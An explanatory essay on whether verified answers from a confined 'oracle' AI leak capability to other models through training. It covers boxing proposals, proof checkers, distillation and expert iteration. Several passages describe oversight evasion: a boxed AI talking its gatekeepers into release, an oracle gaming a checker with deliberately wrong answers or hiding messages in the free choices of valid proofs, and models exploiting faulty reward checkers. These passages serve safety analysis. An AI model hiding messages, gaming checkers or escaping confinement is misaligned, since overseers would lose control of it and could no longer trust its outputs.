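# Why verifiable answers from a confined AI make ideal training data for other models

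## The confinement scheme and the argument against it

A confined oracle is a powerful AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions through a restricted channel. The idea comes from AI safety research, where one long-standing problem is how people could get useful work from a machine more capable than they are without having to trust it. Some versions also limit the answers to what a simple program can check, such as a formal proof, or code with a proof that it meets its specification. People can then use an answer without trusting the machine that produced it. The objection is that correct answers to hard problems are also excellent training data for other AI systems, which the scheme does not confine.

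### Why an oracle's answers need checking

According to the LessWrong reference entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI". An early paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a system with no physical manipulators that people reach only through text messages. It argues that physical confinement closes off many escape routes. It adds that groups with very different values could agree on what a safe oracle is (it stays in its box and answers accurately), even though they would never agree on the values to build into an autonomous machine.

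An AI that can only output text can still do harm. The same paper describes experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded his human gatekeepers to release him in three of five attempts. It also warns of technology with "poison pills", meaning designs that work as promised but also do something else. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) attributes the danger to answers that are hard to verify, which a machine could use to carry out plans its user does not see.

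One response is to allow only very short answers or, as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes, only answers from a list that people already believe to be safe. Another is to allow long answers but check them. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a LessWrong essay on getting help from an artificial general intelligence with bad goals, would release only a provably correct answer to a formally specified question. In the essay's strictest design, even the proof stays inside the box, and a checker outputs one bit showing whether the proof was valid.

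That much restriction makes the AI much less useful. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an imagined dialogue in which the AI may only prove theorems that people chose in advance, a verifier turns each proof into a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. The sceptic in the dialogue grants that this might work but calls it useless, because a verdict on some theorem will not protect anyone from other AIs. The other speaker replies that the box could take mathematics further than people would manage in two hundred years. Most practical proposals therefore release the proof or program, because people want to use it. This gives another model a complete solution to imitate, while a lone 0 or 1 gives it almost nothing, so the objection applies mainly to the versions of the scheme that anyone would want to run.

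### What a proof checker does

People can use a proof without trusting its author because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains this in terms of search. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and an alphabet of *k* symbols gives $k^n$ candidate strings of length *n*. The search therefore grows exponentially with *n*, while the checker reads only one string. The checker for MetaMath, a deliberately minimal proof language, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

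Lean is a richer proof language, popular with both mathematicians and AI companies. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) : P → R := by
  intro p
  exact g (f p)
```

The top line states that, for any propositions P, Q and R, given the facts `f`, that P implies Q, and `g`, that Q implies R, P implies R. The rest is the proof. `intro p` assumes P and names the assumption `p`, which leaves R to prove. `exact g (f p)` then applies `f` to `p` to get Q, and applies `g` to the result to get R.

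Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches this correspondence with the same implication. Checking a proof is then much like a compiler checking that a function receives the right kind of input. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, works out the type of the finished proof and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. If the last line read `exact f (g p)`, Lean would reject it, because `g` needs a proof of Q and `p` is a proof of P. An author who is stuck can write `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean flags the theorem as unproved. Lean's own leaderboard of hard formalization problems displays an open statement with that flag.

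This procedure doesn't depend on who or what wrote the lines, or on what anyone meant by the theorem. Naskrecki warns that a provable statement may not be faithful to the intended claim, and if somebody formalizes the wrong claim, a flawless proof only establishes that one. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with AI assistance, and leave the program and the proof to the machine.

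### The scheme in its advocates' terms

An AI is aligned, roughly, when its goals agree with those of the people it works for. Tegmark and Omohundro's central point is that people can validate a proof "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". They model their plan on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy given specifications. In their plan, AI discovers the algorithms and writes them as proof-carrying code, and special hardware runs only that code. Neural networks help discover the algorithms, but the powerful systems people finally deploy are mostly ordinary programs.

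Tegmark (2025) argued for the same division of labour in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He urged developers to extract knowledge from their most powerful future networks into verified software instead of deploying the networks themselves. In this method, which he calls vericoding, a human writes the specification, the AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small checker verifies the proof. In the tests he reported, AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a programming language with built-in verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Tegmark also conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract this way grows with the network's intelligence. That would help the scheme, but it would also mean that the exported code and proofs embody more and more of what the network can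 do, which is what somebody training another model would want.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend the idea from programs to individual answers. In their "proof-carrying output", an AI takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* with a machine-checkable proof that φ(*x*, *y*) = 1, where φ is a yes-or-no rule that a named authority has published and that a program can always decide. They work through examples in tax computation, the compliance of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. They exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule itself from the method's scope.

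Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work in this direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, its programme director, Ammann, wrote in May 2026 that AI should take on the hard work of search "while the checker stays small and trusted". The programme started in 2024 with the broader political aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifying "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks a timely international consensus is less likely and has shifted money towards tools that let fleets of AI agents produce verified artefacts quickly. If that forecast is right, these tools may produce verified artefacts in bulk without any agreement that powerful AI must be deployed through gatekeepers.

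Morph, a company that builds AI for formal mathematics, advertised "trustless alignment" on the ground that users can validate every output independently. The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* questioned the term, arguing that this is boxing, which polices the boundary between an AI and the world, whereas alignment makes such policing unnecessary. Its author wondered whether the distinction was pedantic. The distinction matters for the training objection because a check at the boundary controls only which texts get through, not what people do with them afterwards.

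Companies already do something similar with models they have not released. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems from an internal version of its model Astra. According to the announcement, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, each argument came with a Lean certificate, and finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at the prices of an existing model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI“奥本海默”时刻* that in November an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Lean team verified the proof. That same month Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported staff fears that the companies' strongest models may never be fit for release. None of these models is strictly a confined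 oracle, since their makers have merely withheld them from the public, but the scheme would make it a rule to withhold a model while releasing its checked answers.

### How a model learns from answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and show it questions *x* paired with the answers *y* that they want. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

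$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$,

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each successive token of the example answer. The arithmetic is the same whether the example is right or wrong, so errors in the examples tend to become errors in the model. Developers therefore go to some trouble to screen their data.

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another AI system, the teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concerns outsiders who do this to commercial models with malicious intent. They send carefully chosen prompts to a powerful model, collect the responses and fine-tune a second model on the pairs. The Forum lists mathematical reasoning, including the ability to derive proofs, among the abilities the student can gain this way.

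Much of the value in such data lies in the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, because it shows a student model how to reach that answer. The Frontier Model Forum describes people extracting even the reasoning a model uses to grade other work, because it reveals how the model spots errors and weighs considerations. A formal proof contains less of this information. The two-line proof of the theorem above doesn't show what its author tried first, or why. A cautious operator would presumably release an oracle's proofs but not its traces, though OpenAI's August release included a model's narration of its thinking beside each solution.

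Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. The model tries a problem, a checker accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, identifies this as the step that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, and contrasts it with the imitation of human-written text earlier in training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build an environment for this kind of training. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving notes that companies already use AI-written critiques to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without perfectly verifiable answers. But a model that never finds an acceptable answer gets no reward and learns nothing from the problem, so somebody else's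 solution could be very useful in that case.

### The objection in five steps

The objection has no standard statement in the literature. Different people have made its parts for different purposes, several of them as selling points. Put together, it runs:

1. A passed check removes the usual reason not to train on an untrusted system's output.
2. The oracle solves problems that other models cannot.
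3. Training on its answers makes a student more able.
4. The student is not bound by the oracle's restrictions.
5. So the scheme spreads the capability it was meant to contain.

The usual reason not to train on a suspect system's output is that the output may be wrong, perhaps on purpose. A checker addresses that problem directly. The 2025 newsletter, commenting on Morph, notes that "verification" in the training of reasoning models is closely related to "verification" in proof checking. In the TWIML AI podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy, one of the people behind Morph, presents formal verification both as a route to safety and as the source of the high-quality data needed to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. This comes closest to joining the two halves of the argument, and Szegedy counts both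 as benefits. However, a Lean certificate does not establish whether a valid proof can still carry something harmful into a student model.

Confining an oracle is attractive only because it can do what other models cannot. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, an essay in favour of taking verifiable programs from an untrusted system, says that such programs could give people new capabilities.

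The writer Gwern made the boldest claim about what the student gains, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced. Gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 is "to generate training data for the next model", since every problem it solves becomes an example for its successor. Gwern was describing a company that trains on its own model's work, with the dead ends removed from the reasoning, and a confined oracle might release much less. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, researchers at Redwood Research consider a case closer to that of a confined oracle. They would train a weak model, which they are confident is not seriously misaligned, to imitate a stronger one whose abilities they want to keep, and they expect to need a potentially huge number of demonstrations. Avni and colleagues include a student in their safety scheme. They want regulators to publish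 small language models trained on pairs of scenarios and proofs, so that reliable proofs become easier to generate.

The restrictions apply to the machine and not to its answers, and the people who design checkable outputs want those outputs to circulate. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), a cryptography paper in which "oracle" means any outside source that a computation consults, aims for certificates that users, auditors and other systems can share and check. Ammann wants verified artefacts to keep their assurances when they pass between organizations. The purpose in both cases is accountability. But a proof that circulates widely enough to convince an outside regulator will also reach outside developers, who can put it into a training set.

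The premises support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that some ability leaks, so a model under no special restriction ends up somewhat better than it would have been. This requires only that some useful answers get out and that someone trains on them. The stronger is that the scheme does more harm than good. This also requires that the leak be large, that it reach models people have reason to fear, and that its harm exceed the value of the answers. Advocates would dispute the last requirement first. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, for instance, argues that formal verification can improve capability and safety together, in which case a more capable model trained on the answers is not automatically a loss. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* concedes that its oracle could be used to find more powerful AI designs, and that public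 knowledge of what the oracle can do would probably draw investment into AI capability research. These harms are similar, though they arise without anyone training on the answers, and the essay still thinks the approach worth pursuing.

The strong conclusion also depends on the alternative to the scheme. Confinement compares well with selling access to the same model, which would let outsiders collect far more of its output than a stream of checked proofs. If the model would otherwise be switched off, any leak is an addition. Developers also have their own models and checkers. If they could have produced equally useful training data without the oracle, its answers add little to what their student models learn, and the strong conclusion fails even if some ability leaks.

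## What a checker certifies about a training example

The objection begins with the claim that a passed check removes the usual reason not to train on an untrusted system's output. How far that holds depends on how many wrong answers get past the checker and how much wrong answers harm a student model. Several experiments have found that they often do little harm, which surprised the researchers.

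### What filtering does to the data

Suppose a share *p* of a model's raw answers is correct. A checker accepts every correct answer, and it also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, which is its false-accept rate. Out of *N* answers, *pN* are correct and pass, while (1 − *p*)*fN* are wrong and pass anyway. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$.

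If *p* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.01, then among 1,000 answers, 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. Nine of the wrong ones pass, so 100 of the 109 accepted answers are correct, or about 92%. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so *f* = 0 and the share of accepted answers that are correct is 100%, even if the model rarely succeeds.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that an answer is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*, and filtering multiplies them by 1/*f*. A checker with *f* = 0.01 therefore improves the odds a hundredfold. If one answer in ten is right before filtering, about 92% of the accepted answers are correct, but if one in a thousand is right, only about 9% are. To get back to 92%, the checker could accept no more than about one in 11,000 wrong answers. Checkers that accept some wrong answers thus do worst on problems that a model rarely solves,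 which are the ones for which people would want an oracle.

Real checkers also reject some correct answers. If a checker accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *s*/*f*. A sound checker that rejects some correct answers loses usable data but lets in no errors.

A bigger problem, especially with an untrusted oracle, is that *f* may not be fixed. The calculation assumes that the system produces wrong answers without regard to the checker. A system that searches for wrong answers the checker will accept can make the false-accept rate for its own output much higher.

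### Answer matching, unit tests and proofs

The simplest checkers compare a final answer with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checkers that developers use in reinforcement learning. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but these matchers also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. For example, a string comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different.

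Answer matching has a low false-accept rate only if the final answer is all that matters. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if the choice must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. There are 3 choices with both mathematics courses and 6 with exactly one, so the answer is 9. Gemma split the problem into three overlapping cases, counted 3 choices in each, and also got 9, so an answer matcher would accept its solution. The researchers read ten of the model's solutions with correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed.

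Unit tests run a program on selected inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. If a bug shows up on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that the program passes *k* random tests is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) calculates that a program with a bug affecting one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 tests about 90% of the time. The paper also describes a bug in the binary search in Java's standard library. The search found the midpoint of a range by computing `(lo + hi) / 2`, and on very large arrays the sum exceeded the largest integer the variable could hold. The bug remained for nearly a decade because nobody tested the search on a large enough array.

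Programmers can choose better tests than random ones, but real test suites still have large gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding the tests in the coding benchmark HumanEval 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19% to 29%. They also describe an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker allowed several attempts found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. This attack is much closer to the situation of somebody checking an oracle's code than honest mistakes are.

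A formal proof covers every input, so it has no such gaps. It can still prove too little. Here is a "sorting" program in Lean, with a valid proof that its output is always in order:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem is that no number in the output is larger than a later one, which is trivially true of an empty list. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

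Mistakes like this are common. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five benchmarks of formal statements found 4,833 problems, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. They also cite a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and then proves them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. So *f* = 0 for the formal statement, but the false-accept rate for what people meant can be well above zero.

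The harm to training depends on what the student is supposed to learn. A proof of the wrong theorem is still correct, so a student that imitates it learns nothing false about how to prove things. But a student that imitates `mySort` learns to write a useless program.

A hostile author could also attack the software around the kernel. Lean can run code while it compiles a file, and an author can add new axioms, so a successful compilation is weaker evidence than a kernel check under a fixed list of axioms. Lean's documentation now describes a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

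Requiring proofs also yields fewer examples than requiring passed tests. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 specified tasks in Lean and then try to prove them correct. It succeeded on 15% of the tasks. On another 60%, the program passed every test, but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample in 50 attempts at each. Newer models are much better at proof, so the gap has probably narrowed, but a developer who insists on proofs still discards many programs that work.

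### Does checking prevent model collapse?

When models learn from the output of earlier models, quality can fall from one generation to the next, a decline researchers call model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a checker can prevent it.

Their main theorem concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers that learn from unlimited machine-labelled data. In the notation above, it says that the student becomes perfectly accurate if

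$1 - p < \frac{1}{1+f}$,

and gets everything wrong if the inequality points the other way. Rearranging gives *p* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which simply means that more than half of the accepted examples are correct. The sudden jump from total failure to total success comes from assuming unlimited data. But the condition is a forgiving one, since a student can outvote the errors in its data as long as they are a minority and don't all pull the same way.

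The researchers then tried this on a small neural network that predicts eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that describe a matrix. After training on 200,000 examples, about 20% of the network's predictions were accurate to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was accurate 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was accurate only 19% of the time. The network's own ratings failed to pick out the accurate candidates, which a checker can do. New networks trained on 10 million of its unchecked predictions did worse than the original, despite having 50 times as much data. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. With that much data, even a checker that let through about half of the wrong predictions was enough to match the original.

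That experiment involved a single round of retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses many rounds. In its model, the student estimates some true parameters θ\*, and the checker accepts data that roughly agrees with its own estimate, θc. Each round shrinks the student's expected distance from θc by a constant factor, apart from sampling noise. If θc equals θ\*, the student keeps improving. If θc is slightly off, the student improves at first and then levels off or gets worse, because it is converging on θc instead of θ\*.

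The early part of this pattern appeared in an image generator that started with only 500 handwritten digits. Forty rounds of filtered retraining brought its error score down to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a filter, the generator that started with 500 digits deteriorated badly. But the filter disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were harder to generate.

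A proof kernel has no bias about which proofs are valid, so this kind of drift shouldn't teach a student model false mathematics. The selection effect could still occur, because easy theorems yield more accepted proofs than hard ones, and a developer who trains on whatever passes will get a dataset full of easy theorems.

### Experiments with wrong answers

Several groups have tested whether removing wrong answers from training data produces better student models by fine-tuning students on reasoning traces from stronger models. The results give at best mixed support for filtering, so correctness may not be what makes training data good.

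Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such datasets. To test filters, they generated 63,200 answers with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, applied each filter, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. No filter beat using every answer, so they left filtering out of their final recipe. However, the filter they call GPT verification relies on a language model's judgement rather than a sound checker, so the result is stronger evidence against noisy filters than against selecting for correctness.

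Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA used actual unit tests in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a set of programming problems. One copy learned from all 445,618 solutions, another from the 151,251 that passed the tests, and the third from an equal number that failed. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in mathematics in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, with about 4,600 traces in each set and a 32-billion-parameter student. *Hint Tuning* (2026), a smaller experiment, compared 1,000 unfiltered traces with the 421 of them that reached the right answer.

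The table gives the students' scores in percent. It includes an arithmetic puzzle that Chandra and colleagues used, which came out differently.

| Experiment and test | Correct only | Wrong only | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues, eight benchmarks | 40.0 | – | 41.6 (same size), 41.9 (twice the size) |
| Ahmad and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 47.0 | 52.3 | 54.1 (three times the size) |
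| Li and colleagues, four maths benchmarks | 66.3 | 63.1 | – |
| *Hint Tuning*, AIME 2025 | 43.3 | – | 50.0 (over twice the size) |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown, smallest Gemma | 36 | 16 | – |

NVIDIA's student did better when trained on failed programs than on working ones. But the failed programs came from harder problems, and the student may have benefited from the difficulty despite the errors. On a second benchmark, CodeContests, the scores were almost the same (15.3 and 15.5). The *Hint Tuning* result has a similar weakness, since the filter removed more than half the data and tended to remove long attempts at hard problems. The gap on AIME, a 30-question exam, is also only two questions.

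Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had one model attempt each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times, then split the attempts into 22,222 that reached the right answer and 25,778 that did not. Student models trained only on wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on right ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the untrained model.

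Training on wrong attempts even improved students' scores on the same problems those attempts had answered incorrectly. One student started at about 13% on the training problems, and reached 36% after training on right attempts and 35% after training on wrong ones. If it had been memorizing answers, training on wrong attempts should have lowered its score. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organize knowledge they already have into a long, step-by-step argument.

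Li and colleagues had reached a similar view by damaging their data in different ways. Replacing 70% of the digits in the traces with random ones lowered the student's average only from 66.3 to 62.0. Shuffling all the reasoning steps lowered it to 56.1, slightly below the untrained model's 56.7. Their slogan, that structure matters and content doesn't, goes a bit too far, because the average fell to 2.7 when they randomized every digit.

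Other experiments show limits to this tolerance. In Countdown, the puzzle in the last row of the table, a player must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to hit a target exactly. Chandra and colleagues found that untrained models scored zero without examples. Three student models scored 34% to 38% after training on correct traces, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. They also asked a model to write completely flawed solutions to ordinary mathematics problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. As the share of these in the training data rose from none to all, a small student's accuracy fell from 23% to 8%. *MindLoom* (2026), which describes a system for generating hard reasoning problems, reports that filtering solutions before fine-tuning mattered more than any other component it tested.

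These results are consistent if most of a "wrong" trace is right. A single error near the end can make the final answer wrong but leave thousands of correct words for the student to imitate. Correctness matters much more when errors occur throughout the trace, or when the task requires exact steps that the student can't already perform. Formal proof is closer to Countdown than to ordinary mathematics in this respect, because one wrong step makes the whole proof fail.

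For the objection, this means that a check often improves the data less than people might expect. It mainly protects against a source that may be trying to mislead. None of these experiments had such a source, since the teachers' mistakes were unintentional. A confined oracle might make deliberate mistakes throughout the text.

### Why reinforcement learning is less forgiving

In imitation learning, the student learns from the text itself, and the checker only decides which texts to keep. The loss is a sum over every token, so a wrong final number is one small term among thousands. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts, and the checker's verdict is the new information. If the checker accepts a bad attempt, training makes that entire attempt more likely. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) draws a similar contrast between reinforcement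 learning and basic language-model training, which rewards text for being predictable whether or not it is correct.

Even so, reinforcement learning can cope with many random errors. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate *f* and rejects correct ones at rate *r*. The average reward is 1 − *r* for a correct answer and *f* for a wrong one, so the difference between them is

$J = 1 - f - r$.

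As long as *J* is positive, training still moves the model towards correct answers, but more slowly. When *J* is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and when it is negative, they favour wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without errors. Some models are more fragile, and one collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

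A checker's dangerous errors are the ones a model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting faults in a checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the keyword "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. In another case, a model learned to exploit a language-model judge that approved empty openings, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

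Errors in a checker do not always cause serious harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined errors already present in a widely used set of programming tests. These errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

A sound proof checker is therefore most valuable in reinforcement learning, where a model would otherwise find and exploit gaps in the checker. Developers can get that benefit without the oracle by checking their own models' proofs in Lean and rewarding the proofs it accepts.

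### Traits that pass the check

A checker establishes that an answer is valid, but not why the confined AI chose it over other valid ones. That choice can affect a student model trained on the answer.

The evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers prompt a teacher model to show a trait, for instance by telling it that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts to express a love of cats.

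The effect can be large. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training, and more than 60% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls. In another, a teacher with harmful tendencies from earlier training on insecure code wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed those with wrong answers or visibly bad content. Students trained on the remaining solutions still became more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

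The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from parameters θ₀, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. Let *A* be the matrix of derivatives that says how the model's outputs respond to its parameters. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *A*Δ. One small training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's moves its parameters in the direction $A^\top A \Delta$, and

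$\Delta \cdot A^\top A \Delta = \lVert A\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$.

If a student shares the teacher's starting point, imitating the teacher on any data, including number sequences, moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or at least not away from them. A student with a different starting point has different derivatives, so its step need not point the same way.

Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. The most reliable demonstrations used OpenAI's models and a fine-tuning service whose methods aren't public, but researchers have also produced the effect in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a risk for a developer who trains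 all of a student's parameters.

Formal proofs leave their author plenty of choice. The short theorem in the previous section also has this proof:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) : P → R := by
  intro h
  have q : Q := f h
  exact g q
```

Lean accepts both versions, and it would accept any other name in place of `h`. If an author makes ten free two-way choices like this in each proof, each proof has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions that pass, and 10,000 proofs can carry 100,000 bits that the checker ignores. An oracle could deliberately hide a message in those bits. Subliminal learning requires only habits of style that reflect the rest of the model, so it can happen without any intent.

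Cloud and colleagues worked with numbers, code and written reasoning, so we can only guess that formal proofs would carry traits in the same way. If they do, the risk depends on whether the model trained on the proofs shares the oracle's base. A rival company's own base model would probably learn some mathematics from published proofs and little else. The oracle's developer is at greater risk, because its next public model may well start from the same base as the confined system.

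## How verified answers are turned into a stronger model

The objection depends on the assumption that training on an oracle's answers would make a student model more capable. Developers already have a standard method, expert iteration, for turning checked answers into a better model. The answers normally come from the model and a search procedure, and an oracle would take over the search.

### The loop

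A language model that writes a proof in one go is fast but often fails. A search that tries many of the model's suggestions, with a checker ruling out the bad ones, takes longer and succeeds more often. In expert iteration, developers train the model to imitate what the search found, and the improved model then guides a stronger search. For theorem proving, the loop looks like this:

```
1  student ← a language model that can write some Lean
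2  repeat:
3      problems ← choose statements to prove
4      for each problem:
5          attempts ← search for proofs, guided by student
6          keep the attempts that the checker accepts
7      student ← train(student, the kept proofs)
```

The "expert" is the combination in line 5, the student plus the search. In a typical search, the student receives a proof state, which lists the available facts and the goals still to prove, and suggests several next steps. Lean tries each one. Steps that work lead to new proof states, and the search continues from the most promising of these until one branch has nothing left to prove. The steps along that branch form the proof, and each becomes a training example. The first proof of `chain` given earlier yields two:

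| Proof state | Next step |
|---|---|
| Prove P → R | `intro p` |
| Given `p : P`, prove R | `exact g (f p)` |

Small improvements in choosing steps compound over a long proof. Suppose, as a simplification, that the student chooses a correct step 70% of the time, independently at each point. It then completes a ten-step proof with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and a 30-step proof about once in 44,000 attempts. If training raises the 70% to 80%, the student completes the ten-step proof 11% of the time and the 30-step proof about once in 800 attempts. Training on short proofs can therefore help the next search find longer ones. But a problem that the search never solves adds nothing to the training data.

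### From board games to proofs

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides. The title refers to the distinction in psychology between quick intuition and slow deliberation, which correspond here to a neural network and a search through possible moves. The program learned without any human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

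Later that year, Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which did much the same for Go on a far larger scale. Its network learned to predict which moves the search would select and which player would win. It started from random play and eventually won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In Go, the rules act as the checker, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. Mathematics also has a checker, but there is no opponent, so somebody has to supply the problems.

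Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used a language model to guide the search for proofs. A step in a proof may require an expression that appears nowhere in the problem, whereas a Go player chooses from a short list of legal moves. In their example, one can prove that 3 + 2 = 5 by showing that both sides equal some third expression. A mechanical procedure has no obvious way to find such an expression, but a language model can write "4 + 1". Their system, GPT-f, proved 56.22% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system.

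GPT-f also used a different kind of model, pretrained on a lot of text, so that gap does not measure the effect of the loop alone. The loop was a modest one, in which Polu and Sutskever repeatedly trained the model on the results of its own searches to estimate which goals it could prove, and the prover improved. They concluded that a developer could "keep training on proofs generated by the prover".

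In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu and colleagues (2022) ran the full loop in Lean, alternating between searching for proofs and training the model on the proofs it found. With the same amount of computation, this solved far more problems than search alone. The model didn't need example proofs for the new problems. Given statements of varied difficulty, it solved easy ones first, and training on those solutions helped it solve harder ones. It solved 36.6% of miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, mostly at high-school level, that has since become the standard test.

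*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind greatly increased the supply of problems for AlphaProof. People have formalized relatively few problems by hand, so the team had a language model translate about a million ordinary-language problems into around 80 million formal statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even an inaccurate translation gave it a valid exercise.

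The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days. The network learned much of what the search had found. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more steps.

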